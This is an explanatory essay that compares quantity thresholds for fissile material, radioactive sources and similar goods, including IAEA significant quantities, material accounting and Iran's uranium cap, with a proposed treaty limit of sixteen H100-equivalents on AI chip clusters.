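# Quantity Thresholds for Fissile Material, Chemicals, Cash and Guns as Precedents for Limits on AI Chip Holdings

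## What a quantity threshold does, and the chip limits now proposed

A quantity threshold is an amount above which a legal duty or ban applies. Governments set these thresholds for goods with both ordinary and dangerous uses, such as plutonium, radioactive sources, industrial chemicals, cold medicine, cash, handguns and powerful computers. According to the legal study *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Biden's Executive Order 14,110 of October 2023 introduced the first working example of a "compute threshold" for artificial intelligence, meaning one measured in computing power. President Trump later revoked the order. Some newer proposals go much further and would forbid anyone to hold more than a small number of networked AI chips outside monitored sites.

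Officials count quantities because they can rarely see what a holder intends to do. A pharmacist cannot tell whether a customer buying a decongestant has a cold or makes methamphetamine, but can count the boxes, and few people with a cold need fifty. Here quantity is evidence of purpose. It matters for a different reason with plutonium, because a bomb needs a certain minimum of the metal whatever its owner intends. A threshold based on evidence of purpose will catch innocent bulk buyers and miss patient criminals who make frequent small purchases. One based on a physical minimum works only if that minimum does not change and nobody can pool smaller amounts unnoticed.

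Lawyers call such a stand-in measure a proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that proxies commonly fail when careless drafting or an unforeseen technology breaks the link between the measure and the rule's purpose, making the rule useless or harmful.

Regulators have an unusually strong reason to accept a proxy for AI, because even a system's developer cannot see the danger beforehand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, makes this argument in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Its researchers would prefer to directly limit what an AI system can do, but nobody learns what a system can do until after its training, and by then containing it may be impossible. A developer can, however,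 estimate before starting how much computation the training will take. MIRI concedes that computation tracks capability only roughly, since better data and algorithms produce more capable systems from the same amount of computation.

### Caps, purchase limits and reporting triggers

A possession cap limits how much a person, site or state may hold at one time, so enforcing it requires knowing how much they hold. A purchase limit restricts how much one buyer may acquire in a set period. Sellers can enforce it by counting what they sell to each buyer, regardless of what the buyer already has. A reporting trigger is a quantity above which a transaction or holding remains lawful but must be reported or inspected.

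The American rules on pseudoephedrine are purchase limits, as are the state laws that allow a buyer one handgun a month. Reporting triggers include the federal requirement that gun dealers report multiple handgun sales, the rule that banks report large cash transactions, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration thresholds for precursors. Thresholds for radioactive sources are similar, but they also impose security duties. The "significant quantity" of nuclear material is also closest to a reporting trigger, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses it to decide how closely to inspect, and a state breaks no rule merely by holding that much. Export thresholds for computers fit least well, since they require a seller to obtain a licence, which a government may refuse. Few of these rules cap possession outright, as the main chip proposal would, at least outside monitored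 sites.

Whatever its type, a threshold needs a rule for what counts towards it. Suppose a town requires anyone who holds more than 100 litres of a solvent to register. A painter keeps 60 litres in her workshop and 60 in a shed across town. If the inspector counts by building, each is under the limit. If he counts by owner, she has 120 litres and must register. She might then put the shed's contents in her brother's name, which works unless the inspector counts by family or by business. Suppose the town instead limits purchases to 100 litres a month, and the painter buys 60 litres on 31 January and 60 more on 1 February. Whether she has broken the rule depends on whether it applies to calendar months or to any thirty days in a row. If she used two shops, a shopkeeper who can't see the other's sales may miss the breach.

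An aggregation rule determines which separate amounts are added together before the total is compared with the threshold. Splitting, which is what the painter does, means dividing a quantity among places, times or people so that each part stays under the threshold. The threshold in the example was always 100 litres, but whether she exceeded it depended on which amounts were added together. An aggregation rule can also be too wide. If the inspector counted by trade association, painters who had never met would become joint holders of a large stockpile.

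### Why AI training takes thousands of chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Developers use large fleets of them to do research, train models and run the finished models for customers, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on the industry, adds up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. The amount of computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers that may have a fractional part.

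Epoch AI puts the largest training run in its figures, that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format that developers now use for training, and perhaps half of that in practice. At that practical rate, one chip would need some 16,000 years for the Grok 4 run, and 100,000 chips would need about two months. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect that runs of more than about nine months are not worth doing, so a developer that wants more computation than that allows has to add hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that by November 2026 the power and cooling needs of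 clusters with more than 100,000 chips had begun to exceed what one data centre can supply.

A cluster is a group of chips networked to work on one job. In a common arrangement, each chip processes its own share of the data and then exchanges its proposed adjustments to the model with the others before the next step, so a slow network leaves chips idle. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements therefore lists a cap on the bandwidth between chips as one means of limiting large training runs.

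*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement methods, defines a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. Like the plutonium threshold, this is a physical minimum. The study distinguishes thresholds stated as a total, in FLOP, from those stated as a speed, in FLOP per second. An agreement must also specify which types of chip to track, according to the study. Its analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether they could also produce violations.

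### The covered chip cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a limit on chip holdings. It is a draft treaty with commentary, released in November by MIRI's technical governance team. Scher and colleagues believe that AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could cause human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop its development, possibly for decades, but acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

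The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need prior approval and have to accept monitoring, and below 10²² they could train freely. Inspectors can enforce these limits only on machines they can locate, so every "covered chip cluster" would have to sit in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition's technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate these clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would still own their chips, and a firm whose chips had to move to a larger site could keep using them remotely. The rule therefore acts as a possession cap outside declared sites and more like a reporting trigger inside them.

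A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. The thresholds are 15,824 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to the chips. The original definition was based on computing capacity alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that MIRI added the memory test to make it harder to train a model across many small undeclared sites.

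Under the definition, inspectors would count chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if someone has networked the chips to perform workloads together. A company with two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building has exactly 16 chips and stays outside the definition, but adding a third server would bring in all 24.

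The threshold of 25 gigabits a second is slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or ordinary office, so a conventional training cluster would exceed it and a household would not do so by accident. An inspector can check location and cabling by looking, but applying the shared-workload test requires finding out what the chips are doing. That brings back some of the difficulty that counting chips was supposed to remove.

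### Why sixteen

The main argument for sixteen is about time. Suppose that someone runs sixteen H100s without pause, each at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, with half of that capacity actually in use. Together they perform

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

The sixteen chips would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in a little over a week, and the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. MIRI, which puts the longer run at 730 days, notes that it would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. The same chips would need about a thousand years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

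The cap supports the limit on total computation by limiting speed. A person below the line could still break the ban on large training runs, but only very slowly. The time needed falls in proportion to the computing power available, so the protection weakens quickly as hardware is added. About 130 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so eight undeclared clusters of sixteen chips would almost be enough if they could work together without loss, which is doubtful.

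Scher and colleagues give further reasons for a threshold of sixteen H100s. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. The training that sixteen chips allow "in a realistic time frame" probably poses minimal risk, provided that a separate ban on AI research holds. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

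By that last estimate, though, a cluster of sixteen chips is already well within the range that authorities do not know how to search for. MIRI admits that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The danger of a secret project is a reason for a lower limit and the difficulty of detection is a reason for a higher one, and MIRI's figure addresses the first concern better than the second. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that sixteen is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe. The later draft allows that the limit might have to fall to eight. Both versions call their numbers best guesses.

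The threshold may also need to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they infer that the size of cluster worth monitoring would fall at the same rate. A threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents would drop to about five after one year, under two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main argument for restricting AI research as well as hardware. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change needs the approval of the coalition's executive council to last beyond thirty days.

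Private owners could keep holdings below the limit without declaring them, so long as nobody networks the chips past the limit, rotates them among sites to evade monitoring or uses them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The paper considers registering every such chip but rejects the idea, partly on the expectation that few loose chips will remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered.

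### The precedents and four questions

The authors set historical precedents, mainly arms control treaties, beside the articles of the draft. For numerical caps they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships; the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; and the START treaty of 1991, which limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. For declared and inspected sites they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the more than 700 nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring. They write that precedent shows such a plan can be put into effect but leaves open whether it would work. The draft's lead author takes the same position in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, using the analogies to answer people who think that regulating AI at all is crazy.

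*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also compares tracking AI chips to controls on fissile material and chemical weapons precursors. Its narrower aim is to keep high-end chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. The controls it describes are shipment monitoring, inventories and location features on the chips.

Arms control fits the sixteen-chip threshold rather poorly, though it is a natural comparison for a treaty between great powers. Warships and missiles are large, and a few governments own them all. Sixteen chips cost about as much as a house, and the possible holders include universities, start-ups, hospitals and film studios, nearly all of them harmless. Policing them is more like the work of a pharmacist or a bank clerk than that of a missile inspector. Domestic laws on medicine, cash and guns are therefore at least as relevant to the low end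 of the proposal as arms control treaties are.

Such different rules can be compared by asking what the number is based on, who does the counting, and what they add together. The number may be based on a physical minimum, a guess about how much an ordinary person needs, or a bargain between negotiators. The holder, the seller, a government or a foreign inspector may do the counting, and each sees different things and has different reasons to overlook violations. What they add together matters because the same number can allow very different stockpiles, depending on whether it caps each site or each owner.

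Finally, thresholds differ in how they treat holders below them. Some rules leave small holders alone, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not. Its general purpose criterion bans holding any amount of a toxic chemical for a prohibited purpose, and its thresholds decide only who must file a declaration. The draft agreement on AI is somewhat similar. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal on any number of chips, and the sixteen-chip threshold determines whether anyone is likely to be monitoring them.

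## Fissile material: the significant quantity and the accounting behind it

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA audit their nuclear material. The IAEA uses reports, inspections and measurements, together called "safeguards", to check that governments do not turn fuel from civil nuclear sites into bombs. The central number in safeguards is the significant quantity, which the 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded".

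The significant quantity depends on the material. Plutonium forms inside reactors. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. The IAEA classifies plutonium, uranium-233 (an isotope made from thorium) and uranium enriched to 20% or more as "direct use" material, because a bomb-maker could use them without enriching them further or irradiating them in a reactor. All other nuclear material is "indirect use" material.

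| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg | One month; three months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month; three months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month; three months in irradiated fuel |
| Low enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
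| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

The quantities include an allowance for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are not critical masses. The timeliness goals, from the 2001 edition, are the IAEA's target times for detecting a sudden diversion. They are strictest for material that needs the least work to use in a bomb, and the agency may relax them for a state it has found to have no undeclared nuclear activities.

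### A goal for inspectors

Inspectors use the significant quantity to define how large a loss of material they should be able to notice. It does not cap holdings, so a country with a large civil nuclear industry can lawfully own more than a thousand significant quantities of plutonium if it declares the material and lets inspectors check it.

A panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, proposed the values in 1977. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the panel described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements, and that the agency accepted them on that basis. The agency's 2001 and 2022 glossaries contain identical tables of quantities.

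An inspector can turn the number into a day's work with a formula for random sampling. Suppose a vault holds N similar containers and a state would have to empty D of them to obtain a significant quantity. To have a chance 1 − β of picking at least one of the empty ones, the inspector must check

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)) containers.

If the vault holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state must empty four to get 8 kg. An inspector must check 88 cans for a 90% chance of catching this, 32 for a 50% chance, and 11 for a 20% chance. The IAEA commonly uses these three probabilities as its high, medium and low levels. The actual chance may be lower, since the instrument can miss a tampered can. A state could also take a little plutonium from each of many cans, so inspectors measure some of them more precisely.

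The agency also needs an aggregation rule. Under criteria that its staff developed between 1988 and 1995, inspectors look for the loss of one significant quantity at each facility over each accounting period. A state that took 5 kg of plutonium from each of two plants would stay below that amount at both, a case of the splitting described earlier. The state might also borrow material from one site to fill a gap at another on the day of an inspection. To catch this borrowing, the agency inspects several sites at almost the same time.

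After inspectors found undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states, the IAEA began in the 1990s to consider each state as a whole. Its analysts now trace "acquisition paths", the series of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity, whichever sites those steps pass through. By the end of 2018 the agency had written state-wide plans for 130 countries. According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), these countries held 97% of nuclear material, counted in significant quantities. The significant quantity has thus become a common unit for adding up plutonium, uranium and thorium.

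### Balancing the books

At most reactors the accounting is simple, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that an inspector can count. It is harder at "bulk handling" plants, where operators process nuclear material as liquid, gas or powder, and hardest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to extract its plutonium.

An operator of such a plant keeps accounts as a grain merchant might. The books start with the opening stock, add receipts and subtract shipments, and the result is what the plant ought to contain. The operator then measures what it does contain. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

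MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A plant that opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives or produces 700 kg and ships 680 kg should have 220 kg left. If the operator finds only 214 kg, then 6 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may equally be stuck inside pipes, or may never have existed because an instrument overstated a delivery. Where operators count sealed items, the IAEA expects the unaccounted-for amount to be zero and treats anything else as a sign of trouble. At plants that handle material in bulk, it always expects some discrepancy, in either direction.

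The larger the normal discrepancy, the more material a thief could hide in it. In the 1970s the agency used operating experience to estimate the expected uncertainties. They run from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing, with much larger values for stores of scrap and waste. These are standard deviations, so if nothing has been stolen, a plant's discrepancy should fall within one of them about two times in three.

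A large commercial plant may reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1% plutonium, so about 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year. A 1% error in accounting for it would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At a pilot plant a tenth of the size, the same percentage error would be 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

Detecting a theft is harder than the measurement error alone suggests, because inspectors cannot raise an alarm at every discrepancy. They set the alarm at a level that an honest plant would seldom reach. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years, that level is about 1.64 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A state that took 8 kg would trigger the alarm in about 6% of years, compared with 5% for a state that took nothing. For the accounts to have a 90% chance of revealing a theft, the missing amount would have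 to be about 2.93 standard deviations, or roughly 234 kg (29 significant quantities).

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the problem widely known with a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* A later essay, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, credits Miller with a simple and stark account of the technical and political obstacles the agency faced at such facilities. Cochran concludes that a state with a large declared plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless an informer reported it.

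### What the agency added

The agency's main accounting remedy is to calculate the plant's material balance more often. In "near real time accountancy", the operator keeps a detailed running record of the plant's contents, with the uncertainty of each measurement, and gives it to inspectors as the work proceeds. In the example, a monthly balance covers about 667 kg of plutonium. A 1% error is under 7 kg, and a sudden theft of some 20 kg would have a 90% chance of triggering the alarm.

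That is a large improvement on 234 kg, but still two and a half significant quantities. The figure is also optimistic, because the amount of plutonium in tanks and pipes does not shrink when the accounting period does. Slow theft remains hard to detect, because random errors partly cancel over twelve months but a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month. If all the error came from calibration, the twelve monthly uncertainties would add up to the original 80 kg.

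Inspectors therefore rely on more than accounts. They install seals and cameras and check that the plant matches its declared design. At the largest plants, they may be present almost continuously, watching key operations and recording the operator's measurements. Automation complicates this work. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) noted that remote handling, which protects workers from radiation and saves money, can also put the material out of inspectors' reach.

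The treaty rules also limit how many days inspectors may spend at a plant. For sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling on routine work grows with the square root of the quantity:

maximum inspector-days a year = 30 × √(kilograms handled)

The kilograms here are "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are the same as ordinary kilograms. The 800-tonne plant in the example could receive about 2,700 inspector-days a year and the pilot plant about 850. The larger plant therefore has about three times the permitted inspection but ten times the measurement error.

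There was more progress at enrichment plants. In a passage that Cochran quotes, Miller reports that confidence in the agency's ability to catch secret production of highly enriched uranium had improved "dramatically" since 1995, when inspectors began to collect and analyse dust from surfaces near the machines. Stray particles are hard to avoid, and their composition reveals the level of enrichment, so inspectors can detect highly enriched uranium without weighing anything accurately. But the method did not help them measure quantity, and according to Miller they still could not detect a plant that made more low enriched uranium than it declared.

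### Are the quantities too high?

In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a capable state could make a weapon with much less material than the IAEA's figures imply. They called for cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their existing values. Cochran repeated the argument ten years later, writing that the IAEA's figures were "not technically valid or defensible".

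Defenders of the numbers reply that they describe the material needed for a first weapon by inexperienced builders, including the usual waste, rather than the minimum an expert laboratory would need. They can also point out that the 1977 panel offered the values as guides to planning. Planning inspections around a likely case makes sense, but the agency's own definition refers to an amount for which a weapon "cannot be excluded". That wording sets a test of possibility, so the critics have the stronger argument if their technical estimate is right.

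Cochran also identifies an inconsistency in the table. Uranium enriched to just under 20% counts as low enriched, so a significant quantity of it contains 75 kg of uranium-235. A state can therefore hold slightly less than one significant quantity of this uranium and still have enough to produce nearly three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. The longer timeliness goal for low enriched uranium is meant to reflect the further enrichment this would require.

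A lower threshold would add a lot of inspection work in some places and have almost no practical effect in others. In the vault with 200 cans, a target eight times smaller would make the theft of a single can matter, so an inspector would have to check 180 cans instead of 88 for the same 90% assurance. At the large reprocessing plant, the accounts already cannot reveal a loss of 8 kg, so a smaller target would only widen the gap between the goal and what the instruments can detect.

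Cochran also objects to the timeliness goals. The agency estimates that a prepared state would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon parts. Its goal is to detect the loss within a month, so it could meet that goal and still find out after the parts were made. Cochran thinks even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Inspectors also visit less often than the goals require because money is limited and governments resist.

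### States with almost nothing to count

Many countries have no reactors and only traces of nuclear material, for example in hospitals or laboratories. In 1974 the agency published a standard "small quantities protocol" for them, which suspends most of the detailed inspection rules while a state's holdings stay below limits set in the agency's model agreement. The limits are one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with less-enriched uranium counting for less; ten tonnes of natural uranium; and twenty tonnes of thorium. The first limit is well under a significant quantity, and the other two each equal one.

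Under the original protocol, a state had to report its imports and exports each year and send design information before bringing nuclear material into a facility. It did not have to give the agency an initial inventory of its nuclear material or let inspectors in. By claiming to be below the threshold, a government could therefore avoid the checks that would have shown whether the claim was true.

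On 20 September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, acknowledged this weakness. It kept the protocol but changed the terms. States with the revised version must submit a first inventory, accept inspectors and tell the agency early about any plan for a nuclear facility. A state that has a facility, or has decided to build one, cannot use the protocol.

The board could not impose the new text on states that had already signed the old one, so each had to agree to the change. At the end of June 2020, nearly fifteen years later, 63 states operated under the revised protocol and 31 still operated under the original, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (2022). In September 2022 the agency's General Conference again called on the remaining states to act, according to Hiroshima for Peace. A hidden programme would face the fewest routine checks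 in these countries, though a single country with no nuclear industry may matter little.

### Adding unlike materials

American regulators face a different danger from the IAEA's, theft from a licensed site, and use a different number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear sites in the United States, requires its strictest security wherever a licensee holds a "formula quantity". The formula converts three materials to one scale:

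total = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

The formula counts uranium-235 only in uranium enriched to 20% or more, and it multiplies the grams of uranium-233 and plutonium by 2.5. The threshold is 5,000 grams. A laboratory with 3,000 grams of uranium-235 and 900 grams of plutonium has a total of 3,000 + 2,250 = 5,250 grams, so it must meet the requirements, though either material alone would be below the threshold. If each of the three materials had a separate limit, a licensee could hold just under each one and have nearly three times the threshold in total.

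The licensee must also add up what it holds across a site and any adjoining sites it controls. Rules on radioactive sources kept in one place follow similar reasoning. H100-equivalents are the same sort of weighted sum for chips.

For plutonium alone, the American threshold works out at 2 kg, a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity, and for highly enriched uranium it is a fifth of the IAEA's figure. This does not prove that Cochran and Paine were right about how little material a bomb needs, because a security rule needs a margin that lets guards stop a thief before he has enough for one. The quantity an inspector aims to detect is closer to the smallest loss that would justify an international crisis.

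The weight given to each material depends on the purpose of the calculation. A gram of plutonium counts for slightly more than three grams of uranium-235 when measured by significant quantities, but 2.5 grams in the American formula. To decide how much inspection a site may receive, the IAEA multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment, so 100 kilograms counts as 4 effective kilograms at 20% enrichment and only 0.25 at 5%. A site that regularly uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a facility and has fuller reporting duties.

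### Iran's 300-kilogram cap

Unlike ordinary safeguards, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers capped how much enriched uranium Iran could possess. For fifteen years, Iran was to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, enriched to at most 3.67%. Other chemical forms counted toward the cap at an equivalent rate. The cap applied to the whole country, so Iran could not avoid it by dividing the stock among sites.

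The gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which about 7.4 kg is uranium-235 at that enrichment, or a tenth of a significant quantity. Negotiators set the stockpile limit together with limits on enrichment machines so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one weapon. They did not derive it from the size of a bomb. Iran had to ship most of its existing stock abroad to comply.

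President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the limits. On 1 July 2019 inspectors verified that the stock had passed 300 kg, and Iran's foreign minister confirmed it the same day. Conditions for detecting the breach were close to ideal, because the amount was small, the inspectors had frequent access to a few known sites, and Iran did not try to hide it.

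Detection did not stop the breach, because Iran wanted other governments to see it and was using the excess to press for relief from sanctions. The United States, which had the most to threaten, had already reimposed its sanctions before Iran broke the cap and had little left to withhold. The European parties waited until January 2020 to start the deal's dispute procedure, and the United Nations sanctions that the deal had lifted did not return until September 2025. Meanwhile, Iran moved to 60% enrichment in 2021 and cut back the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal.

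The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% by June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. That stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Associated Press, via Naharnet).

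The agency has not been able to check the stock since. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites the attacks had spared, Grossi told the board (IAEA, 2025), but not to the bombed ones. The agency's report of 1 September 2026 dates the 440.9 kg estimate to 13 June 2025. The agency could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

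Grossi told the board in November 2026 that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, a power reactor that escaped damage. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany then protested that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half. The phrase means an unbroken record of where material is. When that record lapses, inspectors have to find the material again and establish how much is left. The agency's guidelines call for monthly verification of this kind of material.

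Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what inspectors learn confidential. Iran says it will resume its safeguards duties when conditions permit. The four Western governments replied that no technical obstacle prevented it from doing so.

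Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

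## Radioactive sources: when small holdings count as one

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, factories use them to sterilise medical instruments, and inspectors use them to find flaws in welds. The common materials, such as caesium-137 and cobalt-60, cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but the concern is that they could be used in a "dirty bomb", in which ordinary explosives scatter radioactive material over a wide area. A dirty bomb has no minimum amount of radioactive material comparable to the significant quantity of plutonium. More material does more damage, so regulators have had to set thresholds on a continuous scale.

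### Five categories

The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories by activity, the number of atoms that decay each second, measured in terabecquerels (trillions of decays per second). The scale for each material is based on the activity that could permanently injure a person who handled the source or was close to it. The multiples in the table come from *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.

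| Category | Activity, as a multiple of the injurious amount | In the US national tracking system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Yes |
| 2 | 10 to just under 1,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 to just under 10 | No |
| 4 and 5 | Below 1 | No |

The United States and other countries endorsed the IAEA's Code of Conduct on the safety and security of radioactive sources in September 2003. The code covers the top three categories of sources.

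Because the scale measures activity, several small sources can equal a large one. Suppose a warehouse holds two capsules of the same material, each with six times the injurious amount. Each capsule is in category 3, but together they contain twelve times the injurious amount, which is a category 2 quantity. A thief who takes both is as dangerous as a thief who takes a single capsule with twice the activity, but a law that classified each capsule separately would leave both in category 3.

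### One barrier, one holding

The American rule is Part 37 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 2013. It covers 16 materials and applies to quantities at or above the category 2 threshold. NRC's *Appendix A to Part 37* sets that threshold at 1 terabecquerel for caesium-137, 0.3 for cobalt-60 and 400 for promethium-147, whose radiation is much less penetrating. The category 1 threshold is 100 times as high for every material.

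A licensee above the category 2 threshold must check the background of anyone who can reach the material unescorted, arrange a response with the local police, and be able to detect a theft. Sources that are each below the threshold can also trigger these duties if they are "aggregated". NRC's *10 CFR Part 37* defines this as "accessible by the breach of a single physical barrier", with at least a category 2 quantity in total behind that barrier. The section reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Security zones* requires licensees to keep aggregated material in zones that only approved people can enter unescorted.

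Suppose a hospital has two sources, each at 0.6 of the category 2 threshold. If both are in one locked room, a thief who breaks through one door can reach 1.2 times the threshold, so Part 37 applies. If they are in separately locked rooms on different floors, a thief has to break into both, and neither room reaches the threshold, although the hospital owns the same amount. If the rooms were adjacent and someone removed the lock from a connecting door, the two sources would become one holding without either moving, much as a new cable can join two groups of chips under the draft AI treaty.

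The definition is based on how much a thief could get from one break-in. A licensee can therefore lawfully split a holding with walls and locks, which makes theft harder. The definition gives much less protection against a dishonest licensee, who holds the keys to every room. To stop that, regulators have to rely on controlling who gets a licence and how much each licensee can buy.

### Adding up unlike materials

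A terabecquerel of cobalt-60 is more dangerous than one of promethium-147, so adding raw activities would be meaningless. The NRC instead divides the total activity of each material by that material's own threshold and adds the results:

R₁/AR₁ + R₂/AR₂ + … + Rₙ/ARₙ

Here R is the amount of a material at the location and AR is its threshold. If the sum is 1.0 or more, Part 37 applies. The NRC calls this the "sum of fractions".

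Suppose a firm keeps three materials in one store, with 0.5 of the threshold amount of the first, 0.3 of the second and 0.25 of the third. The fractions add up to 1.05, so the firm must comply, although it has no more than half the threshold amount of any one material. If it moves the third material to a separately locked store, the sums become 0.8 and 0.25, and neither store is covered. The category 1 thresholds are a hundred times higher, so for that test the original three fractions add up to only 0.0105.

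Before dividing, the firm must add up all it holds of each material, including individual sources, material inside devices and loose material. The formula for bomb materials in the previous section works the same way, with three materials instead of sixteen. For imports and exports, the NRC applies the sum to everything in one shipment, so what gets added up can depend on what the regulator wants to protect.

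### Who keeps the records

Anyone who wants to hold a category 3 quantity or more needs a licence that states the type and amount of material they may possess, so the cap is set separately for each holder. The NRC issues some licences, and states that have agreed to take over the work issue the rest. Indiana became the 41st such state in September 2026, according to Newsroom America.

The National Source Tracking System has tracked category 1 and 2 sources since January 2009. Licensees must report by the end of the next business day whenever they make, ship, receive, dismantle or dispose of one. Each entry includes the source's serial number and activity, and the site address. A second system, opened in 2013, lets sellers check whether a buyer's licence is genuine. For category 1 and 2 sources, sellers must either use it or ask the regulator.

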